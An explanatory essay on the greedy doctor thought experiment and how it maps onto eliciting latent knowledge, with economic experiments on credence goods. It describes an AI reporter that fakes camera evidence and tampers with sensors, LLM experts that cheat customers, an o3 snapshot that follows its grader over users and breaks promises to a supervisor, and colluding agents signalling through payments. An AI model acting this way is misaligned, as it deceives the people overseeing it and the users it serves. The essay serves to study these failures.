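# The greedy doctor problem: paying an expert who knows more than you to tell the truth

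## The puzzle and the AI problem it stands for

The greedy doctor problem is a thought experiment about paying for advice that the buyer cannot judge. A rich patient with no medical knowledge wants to stay healthy and hires a doctor to watch for disease. The doctor wants as much money as possible and cares about the patient's health only as a source of money. The patient chooses the payment scheme, and the puzzle is to find one under which the doctor gives the right diagnosis.

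The puzzle comes from *The Greedy Doctor Problem* (2021), which Jan Hendrik Kirchner, then a PhD student, published on the newsletter platform Substack. It was out by 16 November 2021, when an entry linking to it appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, according to the mirror site GreaterWrong (2021). Kirchner posted the piece on LessWrong again on 14 January 2022 (GreaterWrong, 2022). In a new preface, Kirchner wrote that the piece was meant as an accessible introduction to two older ideas and had not seemed novel enough for specialists, but that it overlapped heavily with a report Kirchner had since read on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training an AI to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. That report came out in December 2021, after the first posting, so Kirchner designed the payment schemes before it appeared.

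### Hiring someone who knows more

One of the two older ideas is the principal–agent problem, the conflict that arises when someone (the agent) acts on behalf of someone else (the principal) but has different interests. Kirchner's examples are managers and shareholders, lawyers and clients, and elected officials and voters. Different interests would do little harm if the principal could see everything. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) describes two ways in which the principal may not. With hidden information, or adverse selection, agents know something about themselves before the deal that the principal does not. With hidden action, or moral hazard, the principal cannot see what the agent does afterwards. The greedy doctor fits neither description neatly. The patient knows from the start what sort of person the doctor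 is, but does not know a fact that the doctor learns on the job, and so cannot tell whether any given diagnosis is a lie.

The usual remedy is to pay for results, which Rauba and colleagues illustrate with a gold mine. The owner cannot tell whether the miner works hard. A rich find is worth $2,000 and a poor one $500, and hard work raises the chance of a rich find from one third to two thirds. On a fixed wage the miner shirks, the owner pays as little as possible, and the expected profit is $1,000. A bonus of $100 for a rich find makes hard work worthwhile for the miner and raises the expected profit to about $1,433. This scheme requires the owner to see the gold. In Kirchner's model the patient cannot observe any comparable result, so the pay can depend only on what the doctor says.

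Kirchner also complains that earlier research on such problems considers only realistic solutions and builds in assumptions about how people behave. Kirchner invites readers to ignore practicality and consider even sending the doctor to Mars in a rocket. Carlier and Davidson (2020) give a more serious reason not to simply borrow economists' results. In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*, they concluded that economists' models are brittle and rarely feature an agent more intelligent than the principal, so the findings do not transfer easily to cases where the agent is more intelligent.

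### The model

Kirchner models each visit as a coin flip that decides whether the patient is healthy (H) or needs treatment (T), each with probability ½. Only the doctor sees the result, called the observation. The doctor then reports H or T, truthfully or not. A payment rule, φ(report), sets the doctor's pay based only on the report, because the patient never learns the observation. The doctor's policy, π(report | observation), gives the probability of each report for each observation.

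Formally, this is a Markov decision process, the standard description of an agent that sees a state, chooses an action and collects a reward. Kirchner calls it "slightly pathological" because the doctor's action doesn't influence which state comes next, as an action ordinarily would. Whatever the doctor says, the next observation is another fair coin flip.

Any policy that depends only on the current coin is defined by the probability of reporting T when the patient is healthy and the probability of reporting T when the patient needs treatment. Setting each probability to 0 or 1 gives four deterministic policies. The last column shows each policy's average earnings per visit when a single doctor works under the rule φ.

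| Policy | Report if healthy | Report if treatment needed | Correct reports | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | H | T | 100% | ½φ(H) + ½φ(T) |
| Swapped | T | H | 0% | ½φ(H) + ½φ(T) |
| Always H | H | H | 50% | φ(H) |
| Always T | T | T | 50% | φ(T) |

The honest doctor and the doctor who swaps every report earn the same, whatever φ is. Their reports also look the same from outside, since each doctor reports H and T equally often. The letters are labels Kirchner chose for the reader's convenience, and nothing in the model ties the word "treatment" to the state of needing treatment. Kirchner calls doctors who swap their reports "trolling doctors", although they need not bear the patient any malice.

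In a footnote, Kirchner expects that a biased coin would work in much the same way, but that seems not quite right. Suppose that only 5% of visits call for treatment and that the patient knows this. An honest doctor then reports T on about 5% of visits and a swapping doctor on about 95%, so the patient can tell them apart by counting. Counting fails to distinguish these two doctors only when the coin is fair. A biased coin would still not solve the puzzle, because a doctor who ignores the observation and reports T at random on 5% of visits would pass the same test.

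The table doesn't cover that doctor or one who alternates between H and T from visit to visit. Both kinds of behaviour matter once the patient brings in a second doctor or someone to watch the first.

A reader of the Substack post found it odd that the patient can never tell on their own whether they are ill, since most sick people eventually notice. The reader suggested recasting the puzzle as a one-time cancer diagnosis that can't be checked for many years. This is a good fix because the model describes the period when the patient must pay and act before the truth is known.

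### Missing facts and missing capacity

The other older idea in the post is Vinge's principle. According to *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one in domains too complicated for perfect play. If you could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, you could play those moves yourself and be at least as good at chess as Deep Blue. Since you are not, you cannot predict them. One reader of the entry objected that a person could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper. That is true with enough time, so the principle has to be about limited time and computing power.

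A patient who cannot guess the doctor's next report can still be confident that the doctor will end up with about as much money as the payment rule allows, and every scheme in Kirchner's post relies on that confidence. Similarly, Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* points out that someone who has no idea where Deep Blue will move next can still be nearly certain that it will win. Arbital also notes an exception for very simple and closed domains, where the weaker party may already know the best play. Kirchner's model of a lone doctor is such a domain, because anyone can use the table above to work out which policy pays best and predict that a greedy doctor will follow it. Greater intelligence starts to help the doctor when there is a colleague to coordinate with or a detective to fool.

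Kirchner moves from Vinge's principle to the claim that the doctor differs from the patient only in being better at reasoning from facts available to both. A footnote adds, "You both have access to Google". Kirchner calls ignorance of facts epistemic uncertainty and the inability to work out what follows from known facts logical uncertainty. Someone who wonders whether a particular 300-digit number is prime is logically uncertain, because they already have the number and need only more computation.

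The text describes a patient who lacks capacity, but the patient in the formal model lacks information. The doctor sees a coin that the patient does not, and the patient cannot work out by reasoning how it landed. The LessWrong copy of *The Greedy Doctor Problem* states that only the doctor has access to the observation.

A coin flip is a defensible stand-in for a diagnosis, because a patient who cannot follow any of the doctor's reasoning would find the two equally hard to guess. Kirchner seems uneasy about this, and near the end of the post asks when it is appropriate to model reality as a coin flip, answering "I'm not sure". Reasoning has steps, and another person can often check a step more easily than find it, so a patient with time or a competent friend could catch some lies. A coin that only one person saw leaves nothing to check, which makes the patient's problem harder in the model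 than in the story. The model also makes the problem easier in one way, because nobody, including the doctor, can predict a fair coin without seeing it, while real diagnoses are often predictable.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

The report Kirchner read was *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that works on making AI systems do what people intend. The report's running example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that guards a diamond. The owners can watch the room through a camera, but they cannot operate the machinery, so they build an AI to do it.

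The AI is built around a model that takes the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the footage the camera would record if the vault carried them out. People judge whether predicted videos look good, and another model learns to imitate their judgments. The AI then searches for action sequences whose predicted videos would win approval.

Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, and one of them might end with the diamond gone and the camera showing a convincing picture of it. The predicted video looks perfect, so the search can settle on that plan. The prediction model could predict what a tampered camera would show only if its internal calculations accounted for the tampering. In this sense, Christiano and colleagues say that the model "knows" about it. They do not want to rely on adding more cameras, because a sophisticated enough plan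 might defeat those too and because they dislike the idea of an AI that keeps searching for ways around its owners' sensors.

They would rather get the answer by asking, so they attach a reporter to the prediction model. The reporter is a second output that draws on the same internal calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. The obvious way to train it is to use only situations that people fully understand. A weak AI runs the vault, so any tampering it tries is clumsy and visible, and people can label each scene with the right answer. They hope that a reporter that learns to answer easy questions truthfully will do the same with hard ones.

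To find out how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues imagine that both the prediction model and the people reason with Bayes nets, networks of variables linked by arrows that show which depends on which. The two networks need not contain the same variables. People might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in the robber's pack". The prediction model might have a separate variable for what occupies each point in space. A reporter could then work in either of two ways:

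- The direct translator reads the prediction model's variables and converts them into the people's terms. It finds the point in space where the diamond is and answers accordingly.
- The human simulator takes only the footage and the actions, works out what a person would believe after seeing them, and gives that as its answer.

In the training scenes, a person would believe the truth, so the two reporters give identical answers. They also have identical loss, the error score that training reduces, so the data doesn't favour either one. They differ only when someone has stolen the diamond and the camera still shows it. The direct translator then reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there. People cannot label such scenes correctly, so training cannot use them. Labelling mistakes favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them and gets a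 lower loss.

This outcome counts even if nobody thinks it likely, because ARC rejects a training strategy that fails in even one conceivable situation. In ARC's game, a "builder" proposes a strategy and a "breaker" looks for such a situation. Kirchner's assumption that the doctor cares only about money has a similar purpose.

### How the two problems correspond

In the January preface, Kirchner translates the puzzle into ELK by replacing the coin flip with the presence of the diamond. Kirchner offered to map the payment schemes fully onto ELK if readers were interested. The parts correspond as follows.

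| Greedy doctor | ELK |
|---|---|
| The patient | The people overseeing the vault |
| What the doctor knows | The prediction model's internal calculations |
| What the doctor says | The reporter's answer |
| Observation: healthy or needs treatment | The diamond is there or gone |
| Payment rule | Training loss |
| Honest policy | Direct translator |

The table leaves out the human simulator because the patient in Kirchner's model can't observe any symptoms. The equivalent doctor would tell you what you would have concluded from your own symptoms. If you feel fine, the doctor says you are fine, even if you have a painless tumour. If we add to the model a patient who always feels healthy, this doctor always reports H, which is one of the four policies. Likewise, the human simulator reports that the diamond is there whenever the camera still shows one.

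The analogy between the doctor and the AI weakens in three places, each of which affects how far a payment scheme for doctors could help with an AI. First, a doctor arrives with a fixed desire for money, which the payment rule relies on, whereas training adjusts the reporter itself until its loss is low. In the discussion under Carlier and Davidson's post, one commenter argued that people will delegate to AIs by setting their motivations, and that contract theory applies only as a metaphor for doing so. The doctors in Kirchner's simulations already resemble a trained reporter in this respect, since they are small learning programs that start with no policy and acquire one from the rewards.

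A reporter can therefore mislead people without having a motive. The human simulator is just a procedure that fits the labels, and training may arrive at it simply because it is easier to find. Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022) requires proposals to work even in situations where simulating a person takes far less computation than translating honestly. In those situations, a preference for reporters that use less computation would favour the human simulator. Removing the doctor's greed would solve Kirchner's puzzle, but it would not stop training from producing a misleading reporter.

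The most important difference may be that ARC's overseers know the right answer in easy cases, whereas Kirchner's patient never does. No payment rule for a lone doctor can penalise swapped reports, but they are hardly a worry in ELK, because a handful of labelled scenes is enough to eliminate a reporter that outputs "gone" whenever the diamond is there. The human simulator remains a problem because it gets all the easy cases right. A payment scheme that made doctors honest, except that they might consistently swap the two answers, would be very useful to ARC, provided that it also ruled out the doctor who repeats the patient's own opinion.

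ARC had doubts about schemes of this general type. Its prize announcement says that better data alone will probably not solve ELK, and that the loss will probably have to depend on the model's internal structure as well as its behaviour. Kirchner's φ depends only on behaviour. ARC accepts that it could be wrong, most plausibly because of a method that makes the loss computationally hard to game, but it holds proposals that only penalise behaviour to a higher standard.

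The Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran the contest in January and February 2022, offering between $5,000 and $50,000 for training strategies that survived every counterexample it had published. It received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results* (2022). ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. It also published the main families of proposals and the counterexamples that defeat them. Some of these families, such as rewarding a reporter whose answers are hard to predict, closely resemble ways of paying a greedy doctor.

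## Paying one doctor, for diagnoses or for results

The simplest scheme pays the doctor for finding something wrong. If φ(T) = 1 and φ(H) = 0, a doctor who always reports T earns 1 per visit, while an honest doctor earns ½ on average, so healthy patients get needless treatment. If the patient pays for H instead, the doctor earns the most by always reporting H, and sick patients go untreated. Under both schemes, the report carries no information because the best-paid report is the same whatever the patient's condition.

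In *The Greedy Doctor Problem*, Kirchner simulated the first case. The doctor was a Q-learning program, which estimates how much each report earns after each observation. It picked the report with the higher estimate, except for 5% of the time, when it chose at random so that it kept trying both. Averaged over 300 runs, the program learned to report T almost every time, and it was right about half the time because only half the visits call for treatment. Kirchner calls this an outer alignment failure, meaning that the written objective does not capture what its designer wanted. The result already follows from the table of policies, but the simulation shows that a program with no concept of lying can learn to give the same useless diagnosis as a dishonest doctor.

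Kirchner dismisses the idea of basing the doctor's pay on health metrics. If the pay depends on heart-rate variability, the doctor will find the easiest way to raise it, whether or not that makes the patient healthier.

### The flat fee

A flat fee gives the doctor no reason to prefer one report over the other. Kirchner concludes that the doctor will then report at random, though the doctor could just as well report T every time. Economists usually expect an indifferent expert to be honest. In the standard model of expert services, as Erlei sets out in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), an expert who makes an equal profit on every treatment provides the right one. The model assumes this, and it does not follow from greed. The assumption is reasonable for human doctors, because even a slight dislike of lying would make them honest when lying gains them nothing, but Kirchner's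 doctor has no such dislike.

The tie disappears once looking at the observation takes effort. Let c be that effort, measured in the same units as the payment. An honest doctor now nets ½φ(H) + ½φ(T) − c. A doctor who never looks and always gives the better-paid report gets the larger of φ(H) and φ(T), which is at least their average. So whenever c is above zero, the honest doctor does strictly worse, and no payment rule based only on a lone doctor's reports can fix that. Under a flat fee, the doctor does best by guessing without looking.

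Paying only for correct reports would help if the patient could eventually check them. With a payment of r for each correct report, looking earns r − c and guessing earns ½r on average, so the doctor looks if r is more than 2c. *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation* (Bester and Dahm, 2014) studies a less demanding arrangement, in which diagnosis is costly and pay can depend only on the customer's own account of how things turned out. If the cheap treatment fails, the customer has to wait for the expensive one. Bester and Dahm show that the best possible outcome is always achievable if nobody minds the delay, but in fewer cases the more people discount the future. It is also always achievable if the customer hires different people to diagnose and to treat. Unlike Kirchner's patient, their customer finds out when a treatment has failed.

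### Paying for health

Most readers who proposed a scheme to Kirchner wanted the patient to have that kind of knowledge and to pay the doctor for health itself. One LessWrong commenter suggested a contract that pays more for every year the patient lives, but noted that a doctor might then keep the patient alive indefinitely in a medical coma. A Substack reader suggested a retainer that rises with the patient's chance of dying in a given year.

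Another commenter suggested paying the doctor by the quality-adjusted life year, a measure that counts a year in poor health as less than a full year. The doctor would be paid whether the patient stayed well because of treatment or luck, so they would have no reason to invent diseases. The commenter worried that a drug might completely mask a chronic condition, but wondered whether a patient who can't tell the difference has been treated successfully. That seems right for a disease that only causes pain, but it is wrong for one that also shortens the patient's life or can be cured only if treated in time.

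The most detailed proposal sets aside a fixed sum each year and has the patient rate their quality of life from −10 to 10. If the sum is €10,000, a rating of 10 gives the doctor all of it. A rating of 2 gives the doctor €2,000, and the patient burns the other €8,000. If the rating is −3, the doctor receives nothing and must pay in another €3,000, and the patient burns all €13,000. A low score on a dementia test, which someone other than the doctor must administer, sets the rating to −10. This stops the doctor from profiting from a patient too confused to complain.

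Burning the unpaid money removes the patient's incentive to give a falsely low rating. A patient who kept it would gain €10,000 by giving a rating of 0, however well they felt, and a doctor who expected that would have no reason to keep them well. If the unpaid part is burned, the patient is €10,000 poorer whatever rating they give, unless they make a private deal with the doctor. A doctor facing a rating of 2 could offer the patient €4,000 for a 10, which would leave each of them €4,000 better off and make the rating worthless. The scheme therefore also needs a patient who refuses bribes.

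A reader of the Substack post wanted the doctor to share the patient's interests. The doctor would receive a regular payment while the patient lived, but lose a little for each disease diagnosed and a lot for each disease missed and found later. Suppose the deductions are €100 and €1,000. If every missed disease eventually comes to light, a doctor who thinks there is a probability p of disease expects to lose €1,000 × p by staying silent and €100 by reporting it, and so reports it when p is above 10%. The reader accepted this bias towards overtreatment in order to catch real illness. The scheme works less well when missed diseases stay hidden. If only one in twenty comes to light, the doctor loses at most €50 on average by staying silent, which is less than the €100 lost by reporting, and so never diagnoses anything.

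### A cure or a disguise

All these schemes reward the doctor for something the patient can observe, and the doctor may be able to produce it without producing health. Imagine that the patient pays €10,000 for each year they report being healthy. They develop a serious illness, and the doctor can choose between two treatments:

- A cure costs the doctor €20,000 and adds three healthy years. The doctor collects €30,000 and keeps €10,000.
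- A drug costs €5,000 and only hides the illness for three years. The doctor also collects €30,000, but keeps €25,000.

Doubling the annual payment would not help, because both treatments produce three paid years and the drug would still be €15,000 cheaper. A longer horizon would help. If the cure added five years and the drug still worked for only three, the cure would earn the doctor €30,000 and the drug €25,000. A deduction for hidden illness could also work, but if one in four hidden illnesses were discovered, it would need to exceed €60,000. A deduction that large would give the doctor a strong incentive to prevent anyone from checking.

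Kirchner replied that payments which vary over time can probably all be gamed in some way, and compared them to assassination markets, in which people bet on the date of someone's death and can profit by causing it. If keeping the patient alive costs more each year, a greedy doctor continues until the cost exceeds the payment and then gives up, so the patient who fixes the payments has in effect picked the date of their own death. A patient who understood how the doctor makes decisions could choose payments that delay that date as long as possible. A patient facing a smarter doctor lacks that understanding, which Kirchner thought put them "back to square one".

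Another commenter pointed out that the doctor can also make money outside the contract, and that at some point stealing from the patient or blackmailing them will pay more than the remaining years of fees. The commenter concluded that money and simple metrics cannot create alignment. A rising retainer delays the point at which theft or blackmail pays more, but only while the patient can afford it, and a patient who can afford it also has a lot to steal.

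### What economists have found

Economists call services like the doctor's credence goods. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) uses the term for services where the seller knows better than the buyer which quality the buyer needs. Car repair is another example, because customers may still worry after paying the bill that they didn't need the work.

Two safeguards are central to this research. Under liability, the expert must solve the customer's problem. Under verifiability, the customer can see which treatment they received, so the expert cannot charge for work that wasn't done. Even with both safeguards, the customer doesn't know in advance what they need.

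A standard laboratory game shows what each safeguard should achieve. Each customer is equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and only the expert can tell which. An expensive treatment costs the expert 6 and solves either problem, while a cheap one costs 2 and solves only the small problem. A solved problem is worth 10 to the customer and an unsolved one nothing. A customer who stays away gets 1.6. Several experts set their prices and compete for customers.

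With no safeguard, a selfish expert always gives the cheap treatment, which leaves big problems unsolved, and charges the higher price. Customers expect this and won't pay more than 3. Liability prevents undertreatment, although experts still charge the higher price for small problems. With verifiability, competing experts should charge 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one, making a profit of 1 on either. An expert who charged 4 and 7 would earn more from the cheap treatment, so wary customers would go elsewhere. In theory, each safeguard doubles the market's total income, but for verifiability this assumes that an expert who earns the same either way will be honest.

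*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) tested the theory on 936 participants. Liability made a crucial difference and verifiability at best a minor one. Letting sellers build a reputation had little influence. According to figures from the experiment reprinted in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026), experts who competed without liability or reputation undertreated customers in 73% of the cases where they could, and overcharged in 79%. The market achieved only 13% of the possible gain over no trade at all. Verifiability cut undertreatment to 53% and raised the share of the possible gain achieved to 34%, but theory had predicted no undertreatment at all.

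For the greedy doctor, liability amounts to paying for results, which Kirchner's patient cannot observe.

### Language models as the expert

Erlei and Meub had GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model, play this game in place of people, as both the experts and the customers. They gave some experts no goal and told others to maximise their own payoff, to care only about fairness between themselves and the customer, or to maximise the combined payoff of both. In the repeated version, the same four experts and four customers played 16 rounds, and each combination of conditions ran 15 times. The table compares the games without reputation to the 2011 experiment with people. "Gain" is how much the players gained over everyone staying away, as a share of the most they could have gained.

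| Expert | Undertreatment, no safeguard | Gain, no safeguard | Undertreatment, verifiability | Gain, verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 73% | 13% | 53% | 34% |
| GPT-5.1, no goal | 100% | 47% | 100% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 100% | 50% | 97% | 20% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2% | 89% | 0% | 75% |
| GPT-5.1, total payoff | 6% | 87% | 3% | 95% |

One sentence of instruction changed the experts' behaviour far more than verifiability did. Experts given no goal cheated about as much as those told to be selfish. Without a safeguard, the markets full of cheating experts still did better than the human one, largely because prices were low. The model's customers looked at prices but largely ignored the incentives those prices gave the expert. Experts maximising the total payoff were honest, but without a safeguard they charged so little that they lost money on average.

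In the one-round games with no safeguard, customers avoided every kind of GPT-5.1 expert except those maximising the total payoff, but they all took part when there was liability. Erlei had found a larger effect in 2025 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, running 40 one-round markets for each combination of safeguard and goal. Whatever the expert's goal, every customer approached an expert when there was liability and none did without it.

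Erlei also had human customers deal with Claude experts instructed to maximise the expert's payoff. With no safeguard, between 44% and 50% of customers approached Claude, depending on what data it had received about earlier games, while 66% of customers in a separate group approached human experts. Under liability, 77% or 78% of customers approached the expert, whether it was Claude or a human.

When Claude had data from earlier human games and customers could verify the treatment, it charged 4 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one, making a profit of 2 either way. As under a flat fee, it had nothing to gain from undertreating anyone, and human customers came to it as readily as to human experts. It still gave every customer the cheap treatment. The assumption that an indifferent expert is honest describes most of the human experts in Erlei's experiment reasonably well, but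 it did not hold for this model. Kirchner's pessimism about the flat fee looks better founded than the economists' optimism, at least for an AI instructed to care only about money.

These goals were only sentences in a prompt, and customers had to trust that the expert meant well. In a further experiment, Erlei let human experts delegate their decisions to a language model and choose its goal. These markets outperformed the purely human ones when customers could see the goal, but the efficiency gains disappeared when it was hidden. A greedy doctor would choose a kind goal for the assistant if patients could see and trust it, because that would bring in business. Patients would then need a way to check the goal.

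### Paying an AI for what people can see

The SmartVault's owners can pay only for the results the camera shows. If faking the picture is easier than guarding the diamond, the owners are in the same position as the patient whose doctor prescribes the €5,000 drug.

Some entrants to the ELK contest proposed rewarding the reporter for answers that are useful to a person, such as for predicting what the camera will show next. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) replied that this favours the wrong reporter. The human simulator, which says what a person would believe, can predict all the future video and give the answer a person would reach after watching it. Someone who relies on such answers will predict the video very well, because the answers fit a world that works the way people expect. In the same way, "you are healthy" predicts very well how a patient will feel over three years on a drug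 that hides the illness. ARC conceded that predicting the future video takes extra computation, which might count against the human simulator, but thought the argument would end in counterexamples it already had.

Another response is to watch more closely. Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers keeping a second set of cameras or microphones that the AI never has to predict, and showing their readings to the people who label the training data. The human simulator can adapt by predicting what all the sensors would show and what a person would conclude from them. It doesn't need to know which sensors exist, because it can include readings for any that are likely.

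The owners might instead train a model to predict the reading of any sensor they describe, including sensors they never built. Its training data would come only from real sensors, so its answers about imaginary ones might make no sense. The AI might also find and tamper with any sensor that people installed, in which case the correct prediction would be the faked reading.

Running experiments afterwards has a similar weakness. Suppose the owners regard a vault as suspicious if a few actions can reveal tampering. ARC imagines an AI that can make its tampering harder to undo by spending longer on it. Exposing 200 steps of tampering would take 10 steps, but exposing 1,100 steps would take 100, so the vault would look safer after the worse tampering. ARC says such failures are possible but does not estimate how likely they are. Extra cameras may still be well worth the money for someone guarding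 a real vault.

Researchers can test whether a trained model pursues its reward the way the doctor pursues money. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measured how far some models act on what they believe their grader rewards. The grader is whatever process scores a model's output. When the grader rewards the behaviour developers intend, ordinary tests can't distinguish a model that pursues the grader's approval from one that does what its developers intend.

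The researchers therefore changed what the models believed. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles and memos describing a grader that preferred one style of computer code and users who preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy wrote in the style its grader preferred, the copies were following the grader over the users. The documents had to describe both sets of preferences, because a model told only about the grader might have assumed that users wanted the same thing. In other documents, the grader's preferences conflicted with those of OpenAI's leadership or with a fictional EU law.

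They applied this method to four snapshots from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, taken before any safety training. The model's tendency to side with the grader grew over the run, while its behavior in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), also reports an honesty test in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its task. The late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described leaders who wanted honesty and a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when those preferences were reversed. For the early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%.

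Models that had learned to cheat on coding tests also followed the grader more. On one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for the open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The evidence that the tendency grows during training comes from a single run, and most of the tasks were short programming exercises. Still, the late o3 snapshot is more like Kirchner's greedy doctor than like a program that merely fits its training data.

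This makes the choice of payment rule more important. The late snapshot usually kept its promise when it expected honesty to be rewarded, so rewarding honesty can work on such a model if the grader can tell when the model is being honest.

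## Paying two doctors when they agree

A patient who can't judge one doctor's report can send the same case to a second doctor and pay both only if their reports match. Kirchner objects that two greedy doctors will settle on one answer. If both say T at every visit, they collect every fee without examining anyone. This is an equilibrium because neither doctor gains by changing only their own policy, since a mismatch leaves both unpaid. Honest reporting is also an equilibrium, but it earns the doctors no more and takes more work.

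Kirchner's variant gives the doctors opposing interests. The patient pays doctor A only if both say H, and doctor B only if both say T. In this table, A's pay comes first.

| | B says H | B says T |
|---|---|---|
| **A says H** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **A says T** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

If both always say T, A never earns anything, and if both always say H, B never does. Kirchner hoped that the doctors would take turns, with the patient's condition determining whose turn it was. The condition would then be a focal point, an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it.

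In a single visit, though, A has no reason to say T, which pays A nothing whatever B says. Saying H pays A if B also says H. Game theorists call H weakly dominant for A, because it is never worse than T and sometimes better. T is likewise weakly dominant for B. If each doctor gives the diagnosis that can pay them, they disagree and both earn nothing. Kirchner trained two Q-learning programs under this rule, and each ended up giving only one diagnosis.

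Kirchner describes the programs as forsaking "the dominant strategy of cooperation", but the dominant strategy here is the uncooperative one. Kirchner also compares their situation to the battle of the sexes, a game in which a couple want to spend the evening together but prefer different outings. The comparison doesn't quite fit, because each member of the couple would rather give in than go out alone, whereas B gets nothing from going along with H.

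Cooperation is still possible. When B says T, A loses nothing by also saying T, because saying H would earn nothing either. Honest reporting is an equilibrium even in a single visit, but it is fragile. Any chance that B will say H by mistake gives A a reason to say H. Over many visits A has more to lose by lying, because B can retaliate by never saying H again.

Two doctors each earn ½ per visit on average if they both report honestly, both reverse every report, or alternate together between H and T regardless of what they observe. If they report at random and independently, both say H on only a quarter of visits, and each earns ¼. Cooperating doubles their pay, but they can cooperate without regard to the patient's condition. If a doctor values the effort of an examination at c, reporting honestly nets ½ − c and alternating nets ½.

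### Why swapped reports earn the same

Kirchner then forced the programs to cooperate by rescaling their reward estimates at every step so that each chose H and T equally often. Their earnings rose, but half the pairs reported the opposite of what they observed.

A different payment rule would not have fixed this. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) proved in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* that if the payer doesn't know how common each observation is, no rule can always pay the doctors more for telling the truth than for both relabelling their observations in the same way.

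Suppose 30% of patients in Northtown are ill and the doctors are honest, while in Southtown 70% are ill and the doctors swap every report. Both towns produce the same mixture of reports, so a rule that depends only on reports pays their doctors the same. Likewise, swapping doctors in Northtown would earn as much as honest doctors in Southtown. So if honest doctors earned more than swapping doctors in Northtown, they would earn less than swapping doctors in Southtown. If half the patients are ill, honest and swapping doctors earn the same under any such rule.

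Kong and Schoenebeck consider such relabellings unnatural and risky, because everyone has to coordinate on them. That is reasonable for human doctors, who already share the word "healthy", but Kirchner's programs had no language in common. A language model is probably closer to the human doctors, because it learned from text how people use the word.

A little outside knowledge can help the patient tell whether doctors who agree are honest. If the patient knows that illness is rare, counting reports is enough, as with a lone doctor. Checking one case also distinguishes a pair that is always honest from a pair that always swaps, as does seeing a later consequence, such as a patient collapsing after both doctors said H. Doctors who alternate are harder to catch because they are right half the time, but their chance of passing ten randomly chosen checks is only about 1 in 1,024.

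With more possible diagnoses, the doctors have more ways to relabel them. Five diagnoses can be arranged in 120 ways, only one of which is honest. Some of the wrong arrangements do better than chance, although Kirchner expects them all to do worse, which would make them detectable. If the five diagnoses are equally common and the doctors swap only two, they are right 60% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

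### Messages in the pay

Kirchner would forbid the doctors to talk, but points out that each can still work out the other's report from their own pay. This is true of a plain second opinion, where both get paid or neither does. Under Kirchner's variant, A learns B's report only when A said H, because A gets nothing after saying T, whatever B says. B learns A's report only when B said T.

The doctors can use their pay to communicate. If A says H at every visit, A can work out each of B's reports from A's own pay, so B can spell out a plan in H's and T's. B earns nothing while doing this, but doctors who always disagreed were already earning nothing.

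Kirchner suggests adding noise to the payments or paying in a lump sum, and concedes that neither removes the problem. Suppose the patient pays once for 20 visits. A then learns only how many times B said H, which has 21 possible values, instead of the exact sequence, which has more than a million. This slows communication between the doctors, but they need to communicate very little to agree on a plan to alternate. Two copies of the same program might not need to exchange messages, because each could expect the other to reach the same plan.

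### Many patients at once

*Ensembling the greedy doctor problem*, a follow-up post, tries to make coordination harder by giving both doctors a large group of patients. The doctors get paid only if their diagnoses match for the whole group, and they get nothing if they call everyone ill or everyone healthy. They also earn more when they diagnose more illness. Ruling out those two answers is meant to make the truth the only obvious list to agree on.

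This works well against doctors who guess. If each picks 3 of 20 patients at random to call healthy, their lists match on average once in 1,140 attempts. But if both call only the first patient healthy, the lists match every time, and the doctors get to treat the other 19. A commenter proposed the reverse, where both call only the first patient ill. The post's solution is to refuse payment for any dishonest pattern the patient can foresee and for lists that closely resemble it, but doctors can still use patterns nobody foresaw.

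Other commenters raised problems that are harder to fix:

- Illness comes in degrees. If the doctors agree on a ranking from healthiest to sickest, they only have to agree on where to draw the line. With 20 patients there are 19 places to draw it, compared with more than a million possible lists. The post's author conceded that this probably breaks the scheme.
- Doctors learn the same diagnostic rules at medical school. The scheme pays those who follow the textbook and penalises a doctor who notices something the textbook misses.
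- Doctors could sort patients by race or sex. The author replied that the patient could refuse to pay for such patterns, but the patient would then have to know every visible trait that the doctors might use.

Requiring identical lists also penalizes doctors for honest mistakes. If each doctor is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on any one patient 90.5% of the time and on all 20 only about 14% of the time. With 100 patients, honest doctors would get paid about once in 22,000 attempts. The post recommends larger groups of patients to prevent accidental coordination, but that makes this problem worse.

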